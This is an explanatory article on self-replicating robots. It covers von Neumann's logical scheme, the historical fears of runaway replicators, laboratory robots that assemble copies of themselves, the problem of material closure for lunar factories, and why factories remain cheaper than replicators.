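# Self-replicating robots: could dangerous abilities arise by accident?

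## What is a self-replicating robot, and why does it worry people?

A self-replicating robot is a machine that builds a working copy of itself, which can then build another. Engineers have proposed such machines for mining the Moon, distilling sea water and covering deserts with solar cells. The appeal in each case is that somebody pays for one machine, and that machine and its descendants supply the rest. The same ability worries people because one dangerous robot may soon become a thousand.

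Nobody has yet built a robot that can copy itself from raw materials. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the idea, Taylor and Dorin (2020) call the remaining barriers technical and economic rather than theoretical. They assume that some research group or company will eventually succeed, and expect significant progress to take several decades. Their definition covers a whole manufacturing plant as well as a single robot, so a group of machines counts if together they can build every machine in the group.

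### The basic terms

A *replicator* is any machine that makes a working copy of itself that can also make copies. Brewer's yeast does the biological equivalent when a cell in sugary liquid buds off a second cell and both keep budding.

A *free-range replicator* can copy itself in an unstructured environment, without prepared parts or outside help. A dandelion growing in a crack in the pavement is an everyday example. Most of the frightening stories about self-replicating robots are about machines with this ability.

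Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, who both write on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), use the term *autoproductive system* for much tamer equipment, which can be used to make a duplicate of itself but only with substantial outside help. In their example, a blacksmith can use a hammer, tongs and anvil to forge more tools of the same kind, but the tools do nothing on their own.

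The forge and the dandelion differ in *closure*, the share of its materials, parts, energy and instructions that a replicating system supplies for itself. To use invented numbers, a household that grows 80 of every 100 kilograms of food it eats has 80 per cent closure in food. It may have none in electricity, so a single figure can mislead. In their closing chapter, *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin distinguish production closure, where the machine can make all its own components, from material closure, where it can also gather all the raw materials from its surroundings. They call a complex physical replicator with full material closure "a distant dream".

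A *vitamin part* is a component that a replicator needs but cannot make. The name comes from nutrition, because the human body builds most of its own molecules but must get vitamin C from food. For a robot, the obvious example is the microchip.

These distinctions matter because the word "self-replicating" on its own is a poor guide to danger. A contribution to the Foresight Institute's *self replicating machines and risk* compares two versions of a proposed desktop factory. One takes in canisters of acetylene and other refined chemicals and does all the work of turning them into products. The other takes in cassettes of ready-made blocks and only assembles them, which is perhaps a tenth of the work. Although the second version is less capable, it is far easier to make self-replicating, because a machine that simple could itself be made of blocks.

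*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, describes a similar case in which tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces assemble more arms. Their number grows exponentially (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). But the parts, power and control signals all come from outside, and the arms stop multiplying when any of these stops or the surfaces fill up.

### Von Neumann's scheme

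People have long puzzled over whether a machine could copy itself at all. To build a copy, the machine needs a plan of itself. If the plan must show everything inside the machine, it must also show the plan itself, the plan within that plan, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann removed the difficulty in a lecture of 1948. Von Neumann (1948), in *The general and logical theory of automata*, imagined a reservoir in which elementary parts float in large numbers, and asked whether some assembly of those parts could build others exactly like itself. His design has a constructor, A, which builds whatever machine an instruction describes. It has a copier, B, which duplicates any instruction it receives. A controller, C, runs the other two in order:

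1. C starts the constructor, which reads the instruction and builds the machine that it describes.
2. C starts the copier, which makes a second instruction identical to the first.
3. C inserts the new instruction into the new machine.
4. C releases the new machine, which is now independent.

Call the three devices together D. On its own D is a general workshop that can build many things, and it does not replicate. Now write an instruction that describes D, call it I(D), and put it into D. The constructor builds a second D, the copier makes a second I(D), and the controller joins them:

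D + I(D) → D + I(D) and D + I(D)

The regress never starts, because I(D) describes only the workshop and doesn't need to describe itself. The machine uses the same description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy, and copying takes no understanding. A photocopier can duplicate the drawings of a house without containing a drawing of those drawings. Von Neumann also stressed that the new D is already complete when the machine copies I(D), and that adding the instruction doesn't change D. In Freitas and Merkle's version, the copying comes before the building, and the result is the same.

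Living cells turned out to work in much this way. In Freitas and Merkle's comparison, ribosomes and their supporting machinery are the constructor, the enzyme DNA polymerase is the copier, the molecules that switch genes on and off are the controller, and DNA is the description. Discussing the scheme in an interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner said he thought von Neumann had this right and that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had been wrong to take chromosomes to be both the plan and the builder.

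Because the description is both used to build the copy and copied into it, a robot's offspring inherit changes to the description but not damage to its body. If a robot loses a finger in an accident, its offspring will still have the full set, since the constructor works from the description. But if a fault alters the description so that it calls for one finger fewer, the constructor will build a hand with a finger missing, the copier will pass on the altered description, and every later generation will have the same hand.

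Von Neumann expected most such changes to be lethal, because they would break the machinery of copying. He found an exception when the instruction describes D plus another product, F, so that the machine copies itself and also makes F. If a change hits the part that describes F, the machine still replicates, but from then on it makes something different. An error that spreads is therefore likely to be one that alters what else the machine does without stopping replication, so faulty replicators won't necessarily die out.

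Von Neumann thought there was probably a minimum level of complexity below which machines can only make machines simpler than themselves, so that a line of copies degenerates. Machines above that level can make others as complex as themselves or more so. If he was right, a crude robot would not gradually develop replication by accident. But accidental replication may be easier than his design suggests, because copying alone requires less. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, points out that von Neumann knew his logic was not the simplest route to replication, since he wanted machines that could also evolve. Freitas and Merkle quote the computer scientist Barry McMullin, who similarly argues that a constructor that can build anything is absurd overkill for a machine that only has to build itself.

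The theory also leaves out nearly everything that makes the engineering hard. It assumes that the parts a machine needs float past it. Taylor and Dorin observe that a physical machine would have to collect and store materials and energy, survive knocks, repair itself and clear away dead machines. Von Neumann showed that self-replication is logically possible, but not how likely anyone is to achieve it, on purpose or by accident.

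### From Dyson's egg to Joy's bomb

Freitas and Merkle list fiction writers in every decade from the 1910s to the 2000s who feared that machine life might get out of hand. One was Philip K. Dick, whose story "Autofac" (1955) describes a network of automatic factories that keeps consuming the Earth's minerals after a war. Each factory stays within its own territory, but nobody set a limit on the whole network.

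The physicist Freeman Dyson discussed the idea seriously in a public lecture at Birkbeck College, London, on 16 May 1972. The lecture, *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil* (1972, republished 2002), describes a single "egg machine" whose offspring multiply and specialise like the cells of a bird until they form an industrial complex of any size. The complex could build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. Dyson expected economic growth so fast that scarcity would stop governing how people live, in poor countries as well as rich ones. He also warned that the same technology, used unwisely, "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster".

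The word "used" matters because Dyson assumed that the programs would always remain under human control, so the disaster he had in mind would come from people's bad decisions. He also thought that people might strictly limit such machines on Earth for aesthetic or ecological reasons. Replicators could collect minerals from the oceans, for example, but we might prefer to have corals and oysters do it more quietly. He thought the machines belonged on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where they would use sunlight and rock.

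In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler shifted the fear from misjudgement to loss of control. He warned that molecular machines might copy themselves without limit and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "gray goo".

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to the general public in the magazine *Wired*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines pose a danger that earlier weapons did not, because they can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where messages can also multiply out of control. The worst result there, he wrote, is a disabled machine or network, but robots could do substantial damage in the physical world. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely guarded information.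 He thought the new technologies would need only knowledge, so small groups could cause accidents or deliberately abuse them.

Joy supported this by arguing that in complex systems, where many parts interact and feed back on one another, a change can cascade in ways that are hard to predict. His examples were bacteria that became resistant to antibiotics and mosquitoes that became resistant to DDT. These are good examples of populations responding to attack in surprising ways, but bacteria and mosquitoes could already reproduce, so neither example shows something acquiring that ability. When Joy compares the robot with the bomb, he also starts from a robot that can already copy itself, and he leaves open how it became able to do so.

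Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had written his master's thesis partly on self-replicating automata, replied within weeks. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) recalled that Drexler's book had left him seriously depressed for months. He changed his mind because people who tried to design runaway replicators found it harder than they had first imagined, and because half a century later nobody had made a working self-replicating machine of the kind von Neumann described. He also wrote that anyone able to design a replicator that feeds itself could quite easily design it so that mutations were impossible.

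The history of failure is the stronger part of this reply. Something is less likely to arise by accident if skilled people have tried to build it and failed. But this is only evidence of how hard the task was as of 2000. The assurance about mutations is weaker, because it describes a safety feature for a machine that nobody knew how to build.

Freitas and Merkle offered a different reassurance four years later. They wrote that replication is nothing new: people have always lived among replicators, from viruses to horses, civilisation depends on them, and the record of managing the risks is good. Taylor and Dorin are less reassured by the comparison with living things. Invasive species already cause devastation, and machines that evolved in the wild would not even share a basic biochemistry with the life around them, as invasive species do.

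### Three claims to keep apart

The dispute between Joy and his critics mixes up several questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another. The dispute depends mostly on three claims.

The worry is that designers could accidentally give a machine a dangerous ability, above all the ability to replicate. Von Neumann's scheme gives a reason to take this seriously. In it, the workshop D cannot replicate until somebody inserts I(D), the instructions for building D, and inserting them doesn't change the hardware. If engineers build robots that can assemble almost anything from instructions, what the robots lack for replication might be a file, and files often end up in the wrong place. The obstacle is closure, which means being able to make all of one's own parts. A robot with perfect plans of itself still needs chips, motors and bearings, and it must either make them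 or have someone deliver them.

Documented cases of *unintended capability*, meaning something a machine can do that its designers neither specified nor foresaw, would support the claim that dangerous abilities could arise by accident. The support would be strong if the ability needed many parts working together, and weak if it were a software trick with no bearing on physical tasks such as smelting metal. The claim would be weaker if replication turned out to need many separate abilities that are useless for copying until all of them are present.

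The claim that nobcan foresee what happens once machines copy themselves has force only if the copies differ from their parents in ways that later copies inherit, or if large numbers of machines interact in ways that we could not predict by studying one machine. Population growth alone can be as predictable as compound interest if the population doubles on a fixed schedule. Whether the copies vary is partly the designers' choice. Taylor and Dorin note that people who want replicators for manufacturing usually try to prevent evolution, while others build evolving replicators to get abilities that nobody designed.

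Von Neumann faced a version of this question in the discussion after his lecture. A Dr Weiss doubted that any designer could foresee everything that might go wrong in a machine. Von Neumann replied that a designer needs to foresee only the general types of error. A circuit that tolerates a 10 per cent drift in every resistor will survive any disturbance that stays within that limit, even if nobody foresaw the cause. He also gave an example of error correction, in which a machine errs once in 10 billion operations and a problem needs a trillion, so one run contains about 100 errors. If three such machines are connected, compare results after every step and go with the majority, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about one in 33 million. If copying can be made that reliable without too much extra machinery, the unpredictability claim is much weaker. Evidence that small errors get past the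 checks and build up over generations would strengthen it again.

The factory claim is that ordinary factories will always be the cheaper and more reliable way to make robots. Freitas and Merkle give one reason to believe it, which is that a device can be simpler, smaller and better suited to its job if it does not have to carry the means of its own reproduction. Falling prices for factory-made robots would also support the claim. Taylor and Dorin give reasons to doubt it. Someone has to build and deliver only the first replicator, and its long-term reliability matters less if it makes a copy before it breaks. These advantages could make replicators the better choice in places where nobody can put a factory. "Always" may also be too strong because a factory automated enough to build a second factory would itself be a replicator under Taylor and Dorin's definition.

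The factory claim affects how much the other two matter. If factories are cheaper than replicators, most companies will have no reason to build anything close to a replicator, so few machines will exist in which the accident could happen. Cost would do less to deter someone who wanted a replicator as a weapon, and Joy had such people in mind as well as careless engineers.

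## How close have engineers come to a robot that builds itself?

Engineers have built several robots that can assemble a copy of themselves from parts that people made. Those parts already include most of what is hard to make in a robot, including the motors, the chips and usually the program. Nobody has built a robot that makes its own motors and chips.

### Robots that assemble robots

In 2001, Jackrit Suthakorn, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, built a Lego-based robot to find out whether a robot could handle its own parts. Freitas and Merkle describe how it made a copy of itself from seven subassemblies, including two motors, two wheels and a gripper, while a person steered it throughout by remote control. The robot slid the motors into a narrow slot that aligned them, pushed until they snapped together, and took the pair to another fixture to attach the wheels.

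Two years later, *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system* (Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian, 2003) described a robot that no longer needed an operator. It had only four parts: a controller, a left tread, a right tread and a gripper unit with sensors. The team laid out the parts for a copy at known places on a 2-by-3-metre surface, with blue lines between them. The robot followed a line to the right tread, gripped it, turned until a sensor found the next line, and carried the tread to a silver spot where the new controller lay. It then let go of the tread and gave it a final push, while magnets and shaped blocks helped the two pieces lock together. The robot made two more trips, for the left tread and the gripper unit, to complete the copy. Twenty seconds later the copy switched itself on, drove to the starting point and began the same process.

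According to Freitas and Merkle, making one copy took 135 seconds. The team ran more than 20 trials and saw slight grasping errors in a few, where someone had placed a part badly. The copies could also make copies, which meets the "fertility test" that a 1980 NASA study had recommended for such demonstrations.

But the experimenters supplied the robot's controller whole, with its program inside, so in von Neumann's scheme they copied I(D) themselves. Suthakorn and Chirikjian accepted that a truly self-replicating robot would ideally assemble all its own subsystems from the most fundamental components. In a 2003 course at Johns Hopkins, students had a small version of that task, which was to build a robot arm that could copy its own control circuit and program, using Lego pieces with transistors and resistors inside. The program could have at most 100 bits, about enough to store a dozen letters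 of text.

Cornell University's 2005 robots were made of identical parts, which avoided the problem of matching different ones. The university's *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005) describes cubes about 10 centimetres on a side, each with a motor, electromagnets on its faces and the complete program for replication. A diagonal cut lets each cube swivel, so a stack can bend. To copy itself, a stack of four bends over and sets its top cube on the table, then picks up fresh cubes from "feeding stations" and adds them to the new stack. One robot cannot reach over another of the same height, so the unfinished copy has to help by standing itself up. The whole process takes two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. The cubes draw power through contacts in the table, and replication stops unless the experimenters keep supplying cubes.

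The Cornell group then asked whether a computer could find such a design unaided. Zyga (2007), in *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction*, reports that they used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs at random and keeps the better ones. It first searched for a flat robot shape that could reach the loose modules around it, and then for a sequence of movements that would build a replica. It found three robots that could make complete copies of themselves. This shows that such a search can discover replication, but the researchers had made replication its goal, and the modules already contained everything a replica needed except the plan.

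All these machines need parts in known places. Saul Griffith, Dan Goldwater and Joseph Jacobson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) removed that requirement by letting the parts arrive at random, as they do in a living cell. Their small robotic blocks drifted on an air table like pucks in air hockey. According to Levine (2005), in *Machines making other machines*, each block has hooks, sensors to identify its neighbours, and a program specifying which blocks to hold and which to ignore. A correctly ordered chain helps loose blocks form another chain like it, so correct chains multiply. Live Science's *New 'Biological' Robots Build Themselves* reports that the chains had five blocks in two colours, in orders such as yellow, green, green, yellow, yellow. A block let go if the one beside it was the wrong colour.

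The product in this case is only a sequence of colours, and a chain of blocks can't pick anything up. In his MIT thesis, *Growing Machines*, Griffith suggested that a system with only four kinds of tile could copy a string of tiles and then fold the string into any three-dimensional shape. The string would serve as both the instructions and the material of the body. Folding would produce only a shape, though, and a working robot also needs parts that move and compute.

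The Johns Hopkins group meanwhile tried to make the supplied parts simpler. In *Robotic self-replication*, Lee and Chirikjian (2007) built a robot that assembles six subsystems, to learn where the hardware fails when the parts are less complex. They followed it in 2010 with *An autonomous robot that duplicates itself from low-complexity components*.

### Newer robots, same division of labour

More recent work has aimed at robots that do something useful once built. In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld (2024) describe a robot they built at MIT that walks over a lattice and extends it block by block. It can also build a second robot to share the work. Each robot consists of eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. An earlier version held its modules together with magnets, which were too weak for one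 robot to build another. In the new version, small heaters melt solder, which joins the modules as it cools.

Solder is strong enough, but each joint takes about six minutes, so the seven joints in a robot take at least 42 minutes, not counting movement. A person feeds in each module by hand, and a central computer sends the commands over Wi-Fi. The motors are standard hobby servos from a retailer. As at Cornell, the half-built robot has to move itself so that the first robot can reach the next joint. Once the second robot was finished, the two worked together on a small beam that could carry a robot's weight.

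Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the MIT laboratory, told MIT News in 2022 that a fully autonomous system, one that could build larger robots and plan the best order of construction, was "still years away". The group's later work, such as *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Richard and colleagues, 2025), deals mainly with building structures larger than the machines that make them.

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), from Columbia University, describes robots made of bars that lengthen and shorten and have magnets at their ends. Each bar, called a "Truss Link", weighs 280 grams and stretches from 28 to 43 centimetres. One link can only crawl back and forth. Three can join into a triangle or a three-pointed star, and six can fold into a pyramid (a tetrahedron). The pyramid can pick up a seventh link and use it as a walking stick, which makes it over 66.5 per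 cent faster down a slope. In another demonstration, the robot dropped a link with a dead battery and picked up another.

The experiment closest to replication used a pyramid-shaped robot with a walking stick, standing on a platform with a slot in it. A triangular robot and a star-shaped one crawled underneath and joined at one corner. The robot above lowered its stick through the slot, caught that corner and lifted, and the links below shuffled until they closed into a new pyramid. One run took about ten minutes. The group ran 61 trials while changing the set-up, and after the last change, three in ten succeeded. The new pyramid still had to find a seventh link to match the robot that had helped it form.

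A human operator controlled the links from a keyboard in every physical experiment. To see what would happen without an operator, the group simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each in which the links moved at random. The links formed a flat six-link shape, the stage before the pyramid, in 44.3 per cent of the runs, partly because they started close together, but they never formed a pyramid. Wyder and colleagues still conclude that more runs would have produced one, and that the links could "grow" even if they acted at random. They may be right, but that would mean only that the chance is above zero. With no pyramid in 2,000 runs, the chance is probably below about 0.15 per cent per run and could be far lower. The links are also built to snap together whenever their magnets meet, which already makes accidental assembly easier in the simulation.

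| Robot | What one copy needs ready-made | Time for one copy | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suthakorn and colleagues, 2003 | 4 different units, including a complete controller | 135 seconds | Parts at known places, painted guide lines |
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | 4 identical cubes, each with a motor, chip and program | About 2.5 minutes | Feeding stations, power from the table |
| MIT chains, 2005 | 5 blocks, each with hooks, sensors and a program | Depends on chance meetings | Air table to move the blocks |
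| Smith and colleagues, 2024 | 8 modules of three types | At least 42 minutes | Hand feeding, commands from a central computer |
| Wyder and colleagues, 2024 | 6 identical links for a basic pyramid | About 10 minutes | Human operator, slotted platform |

### Why complex parts make copying easy

Suthakorn's robot could copy itself in about two minutes because it had only three things to carry. If the experimenters had supplied gears, wires and bare circuit boards, copying itself would have taken hundreds of finer steps, any of which could have gone wrong.

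Reliability falls sharply as the number of steps grows. If a robot performs each step correctly with probability *p*, and cannot notice or repair a mistake, it completes a job of *N* steps correctly with probability *pᴺ*. For example, if *p* is 99 per cent, 97 per cent of copies come out right when the job takes 3 steps, but only about one in 23,000 does when it takes 1,000.

Checking the work helps a great deal, so the MIT blocks that let go of a wrong neighbour are important even though the chains do nothing. If the robot in the illustration detected 99 of every 100 mistakes and repeated those steps, its success rate over 1,000 steps would rise to about 90 per cent. But the robot needs sensors to detect mistakes, and a complete replicator would have to make those sensors too.

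The Cornell group's argument that simplicity helps is consistent with this, because it supports having few *types* of part. Zyga reports the group's comparison with living things, which build enormous numbers of protein molecules from only 20 types of amino acid. Cornell's cubes are all the same, but each one contains a motor and a computer. No stack of cubes can make a cube, whereas bacteria such as *E. coli* can make all 20 amino acids from simpler chemicals.

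Some replicators do have simple parts. Cornell's account mentions a device made of wooden tiles, which tumble into a copy of an existing arrangement when someone shoves them. The device is easy to copy because it is so simple. Replication is harder when a robot must have simple parts and also do useful work, because the robot must make or assemble whatever the parts lack.

For this reason the Cornell researchers prefer to treat self-replication as a matter of degree. On their scale a machine scores lower if its copies are imperfect, if it needs special surroundings or much outside help, or if it is very simple. Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, had a similar idea in 1967. According to Taylor and Dorin's chapter *More Recent Developments*, he used the word *Rahmen* (frame) for everything a replicating machine needs from its surroundings, including materials, energy, tools, prefabricated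 parts and information. A machine that needs a more complicated frame is less independent. Zuse thought the most practical design would keep the control system outside the machine, but he admitted that people might then doubt whether it was self-replicating at all.

### A printer that prints its own parts

The robots above can assemble parts but cannot make them. RepRap, an open-source project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath, worked on making the parts. A RepRap is a 3D printer that melts plastic and lays it down in thin layers. Many of its brackets and gears are plastic, so it can print copies of them for another printer. In 2008 the team assembled a second machine using parts printed by the first, and the second began printing parts for a third.

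In their 2011 paper on the project, Rhys Jones and colleagues report that the machine prints roughly half of its own parts by number, not counting nuts and bolts. People buy the rest and assemble the printer. This is real progress in closure, because the machine starts from plain plastic filament instead of finished modules. But counting by number makes the machine look more self-sufficient than it is, because a plastic bracket counts as much as a circuit board. In *This Robot Could Ultimately Assemble Robots That Assemble Robots*, Coward judges that the goal of printers printing printers remains largely unmet because so many of the components are electronic or metal.

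A RepRap and an assembly robot together still could not build copies of themselves, because neither can make the motors and chips that both use. Taylor and Dorin report rapid progress towards printing whole robots, but as of 2020 no printer could, in the general case, print a robot unaided with its electronics, power source and moving parts.

### From ore to robot

Even a simple robot like the Columbia link contains small motors, strong neodymium magnets, springs, batteries and electronics, and its materials cost more than $200. To make these parts without human industry, a robot would have to start with mining.

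The ores of neodymium, copper, iron and lithium rarely lie in the same place. A robot that stayed at one site would have to redesign itself around the elements it found there, and one that travelled would have to carry its whole factory or send for it. The choice of elements is narrower still on the Moon, where the soil has plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium but very little carbon or copper, so even ordinary plastic and wire would be hard to make.

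Refining comes next, and each material needs its own process. Iron ore must lose its oxygen in a furnace or a chemical cell. Neodymium occurs mixed with other rare-earth elements that behave almost identically, and separating them takes many stages and a supply of chemicals that the factory must recover or replace. Silicon for chips must contain fewer than one foreign atom in a billion.

The factory must then make precise parts from the refined metal. A bearing runs smoothly only if its balls are nearly perfect spheres of the same size, and a machine that grinds them needs good bearings of its own. A worn or crude tool tends to make cruder tools, unless the factory can measure and correct its work.

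A factory uses motors throughout, in its diggers, pumps, printers and arms. Ellery (2020), in *Biological machine from engineering materials*, treats 3D-printing an electric motor from basic materials as the key to a self-replicating machine for the Moon. He reasons that life must have emerged from the raw materials available on Earth, and that a lunar machine must likewise make do with what is there. A motor needs iron to guide magnetism, a metal that conducts well, and insulation to prevent short circuits. If one printer can combine these, many parts no longer have to be imported, though the chips that control the motors still do.

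Most of the laboratory robots attempt only assembly, but a newly assembled machine also needs calibration so that it can track the position of its own hand. *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems* (Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy, 2011) describes a simulation of a flat robot arm that picks up and places the components of another arm. Small placement errors in one arm led to larger errors in the next, until the process failed. When the arm could sense and correct its errors, the line of copies continued.

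Kabamba and colleagues also formalized von Neumann's guess about a minimum level of complexity. They ranked machines by their ability to make other machines, and proved that in most cases the offspring rank strictly lower than the parent. Only machines above a certain threshold avoid this decline. In the simulation, the arm that corrected its errors was above the threshold and the uncorrected arm was below it. An assembly robot can therefore make a copy that looks good even though its line will eventually die out.

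### What 95 per cent closure leaves out

The most detailed early plan for doing all this came from a 1980 NASA summer study, whose report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, was edited by Freitas and William Gilbreath. The team designed a lunar factory that would grow from a seed of about 100 tonnes. Robots would mine the soil, chemical plants would separate it into useful elements, and workshops would turn these into parts and assemble them. The seed would produce its own mass in machinery each year, or roughly 270 kilograms a day.

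The report based its closure figures on earlier studies of space manufacturing, which had estimated that factories could supply 90 to 96 per cent of their own needs. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent were vitamin parts such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Those estimates were for plants that did not replicate, so they may be too high for a replicator. NASA never built the factory, and the figures remain design estimates.

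If a seed has mass *M* and closure *c* by mass, each copy needs (1 − *c*) × *M* of imported material. A 100-tonne seed with 95 per cent closure therefore needs 5 tonnes of imports per copy, or 5,000 tonnes for 1,000 copies. At 90 per cent closure, 1,000 copies need 10,000 tonnes, and at 99 per cent they need 1,000 tonnes.

A factory that makes 95 per cent of its own mass is still a long way from independence, although its owner would be delighted to get 20 tonnes of factory from every imported tonne. If ships bring 50 tonnes of vitamin parts a year, the population can grow by ten factories a year, however many already exist. If the ships stop, growth stops as soon as the stores run out.

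Closure by mass is also a poor measure of how much work remains. A 60-kilogram robot that could make every part of itself except 200 grams of chips would have closure of about 99.7 per cent, but without the chips it could make no working copies.

Of the remaining parts, electronics are the hardest to make because of the machinery they require. Chip makers print layers of patterns far finer than a hair onto ultra-pure silicon, in rooms almost free of dust. A single lithography machine for printing the finest patterns weighs more than the 100-tonne lunar seed. A replicator could use older, cruder chips, which can be made with much smaller tools, but any chip plant requires pure gases, lenses, vacuum pumps and measuring instruments.

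If the seed includes a chip plant, the factory must also copy that plant, including its lenses and pumps, and the machines that make lenses and pumps, and so on. Each machine added to make a missing part may need several other parts that the factory can't yet make. The designer has to find a set of machines that can make every part of every machine in the set. Taylor and Dorin trace a name for this, the "fixed point problem of components", to the computer scientist Michael Arbib.

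Chips are the most expensive parts to make on site, but they are light, so they are among the cheapest to ship per robot. A designer might therefore stop before reaching 100 per cent closure, because the last few per cent would cost the most and save the least freight.

*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, a 2013 plan by Philip Metzger and colleagues, deliberately starts with a "sub-replicating" system on the Moon, which people operate from Earth and which can make only part of what it needs. Each generation of equipment builds a somewhat more capable one, while Earth supplies what is still too difficult to make there. The system reaches full closure, meaning it can make everything it needs, at the end of the process.

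In a model by Metzger and colleagues, landing about 12 tonnes on the Moon over some 20 years could lead to 156 tonnes of industrial equipment, including 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes of imports to speed up manufacturing, the result could be as high as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. The gap between these outcomes shows how sensitive the model is to assumptions about production speed. The researchers describe their modelling as simple and call for further analysis. Their plan makes the NASA seed look unnecessarily ambitious, because engineers could send the first machine before perfecting a complete replicator. But the plan still depends on the machines eventually making their own electronics, the step with the least evidence behind it.

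### Is Optimus a von Neumann machine?

In February 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, predicted that the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, would become the first von Neumann machine and could build a civilisation unaided on any suitable planet. Teslarati's *Elon Musk reiterates Tesla Optimus’ most sci-fi potential yet* describes such a machine as able to travel to other worlds and copy itself from local materials without outside help. This would require full closure, meaning that the robot could make all of its own parts, including the chips.

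Tesla's robot was then at a much earlier stage. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) notes that Tesla missed Musk's target of roughly 10,000 Optimus robots for 2025. In January 2026 he admitted that no Optimus robots were doing useful work in the company's factories. On Tesla's earnings call for the first quarter, he said production would begin in late July or August, on a new line replacing one that had made cars. He would not give a production target for the year but expected the robots to begin with "simple skills in the factory".

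Musk also said on the call that Optimus has 10,000 unique parts, none of which had been through mass production. The laboratory robots used one to six kinds of ready-made unit. If assembling an Optimus took one step per part, a robot that could not correct mistakes would need an error rate of about one in 14,400 steps or lower to have an even chance of finishing a copy. This estimate covers only assembly, not making the parts.

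The claim is more sensible when applied to human industry as a whole, which already makes every mine, furnace and chip plant it uses, with human labour as one of the inputs. If humanoid robots could do all the jobs that people do in that system, the robots and factories together would form a replicator. Plants where robots help to build robots are a small step in that direction. This argument is much stronger for humanoids than for Cornell's cubes, because a humanoid could in principle use existing tools and factories.

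But this version works only where factories already exist. On another planet, the robots would have to bring an industrial economy with them or build one from the soil, and they would face the same shortage of chips and bearings as the NASA factory. Musk gave no date, so a slow start does not refute him, but his prediction depends on skills that Optimus had not demonstrated when he made it, starting with useful work on an ordinary factory floor.

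## Is it cheaper and more reliable to make robots in a factory?

Factories are almost certainly the cheaper and more reliable way to make robots that people on Earth want in large numbers. Nobody has ever filled an order with self-replicating robots, so there are no cost records to compare with a factory's. But manufacturers know why factories are cheap, and most of the reasons would still apply if somebody built a working replicator.

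### What a factory saves

Specialised machines work faster than general ones. A robot arm that does many jobs has to change tools and programs between them, while a machine that only winds motor coils can run at full speed all day. In *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*, an online debate about robots that would assemble their own copies, one participant pointed out that 3D printers can make almost any small plastic object but have not undercut ordinary factories on cheap plastic goods. If, for example, a moulding machine makes a gear every 20 seconds and a printer takes an hour, one moulding machine does the work of 180 printers.

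Robots made in a factory also don't need to copy themselves, and Phoenix and Drexler give a general rule that products that cannot replicate are more efficient than products that can. A cleaning robot that could build another would have to carry manufacturing equipment that sat idle whenever the robot was cleaning.

Freitas and Merkle apply the same idea to medical devices that work inside the body. They would make the devices in a controlled plant, inject them into the patient and remove them when the job is done. The devices should not replicate, but the equipment in the plant could, so the rule applies to the products and not necessarily to the machines that make them.

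A factory spreads its fixed cost over everything it makes. If it costs *F* to build, and each robot then costs *v* in parts, labour and energy, the cost of each of *n* robots is *F*/*n* + *v*. Replicators have a starting cost too, *S*, which covers developing and building the first machine. If each copy then costs *w*, the cost per robot is *S*/*n* + *w*. By Phoenix and Drexler's rule *w* should be larger than *v*, because every copy contains extra equipment. Replicators are then cheaper only if *S* is smaller than *F*, and only for orders below

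*n* = (*F* − *S*) / (*w* − *v*)

The table shows an invented case in which the factory costs $200 million to build and $15,000 per robot to run, while the replicators cost $20 million to develop and $30,000 per copy.

| Robots made | Cost of each from the factory | Cost of each from replicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $215,000 | $50,000 |
| 12,000 | About $31,700 | About $31,700 |
| 100,000 | $17,000 | $30,200 |

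The low starting cost is a generous assumption. A full replicator with its own chip plant would probably cost far more to develop than a factory that buys its chips, and if *S* is as large as *F*, the factory is cheaper at every volume. The replicators in the table are more plausible as simple machines that assemble bought parts. They might suit somebody who wanted a few hundred robots of an unusual design. A participant in the debate defended them for this use, pointing out that 3D printing undercuts factories on small orders.

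### Templeton's race

The obvious objection to factories is that they stay the same size while replicators multiply. Brad Templeton, who worked with the Foresight Institute, answered this objection in *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* (2005). The inventor Ray Kurzweil had told him that people in nanotechnology seemed to be abandoning replicators for political reasons, and that the world would still need them as a defence against hostile ones. Templeton thought there were also good engineering reasons to abandon them.

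He imagined a new disease, and asked how quickly somebody could make a billion "phages", tiny machines that hunt down whatever causes it. A self-replicating phage must build the working parts of its copy, which takes a time *T*w, and also the parts that do the copying, which takes *T*r. One generation therefore takes

*T*make = *T*w + *T*r

Templeton allowed half an hour to build a phage's constructor and another half hour to build its working parts, so a self-replicating population doubles every hour. One phage becomes about a billion after 30 doublings, or 30 hours. A factory that already has a billion constructors builds only the working parts, so it delivers its first billion phages in half an hour. He compared the factory to bone marrow, which makes red blood cells that cannot copy themselves.

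Templeton accepted that replicators would eventually overtake a factory of fixed size. By his numbers, the factory makes 2 billion phages an hour, and the replicators catch up after about 36 hours, when there are roughly 70 billion of each. He proposed letting the factory grow in an emergency by having its constructors first build more constructors. They could do this in less than *T*r, because a constructor that relies on the factory's structure and central computer is simpler than a complete replicator.

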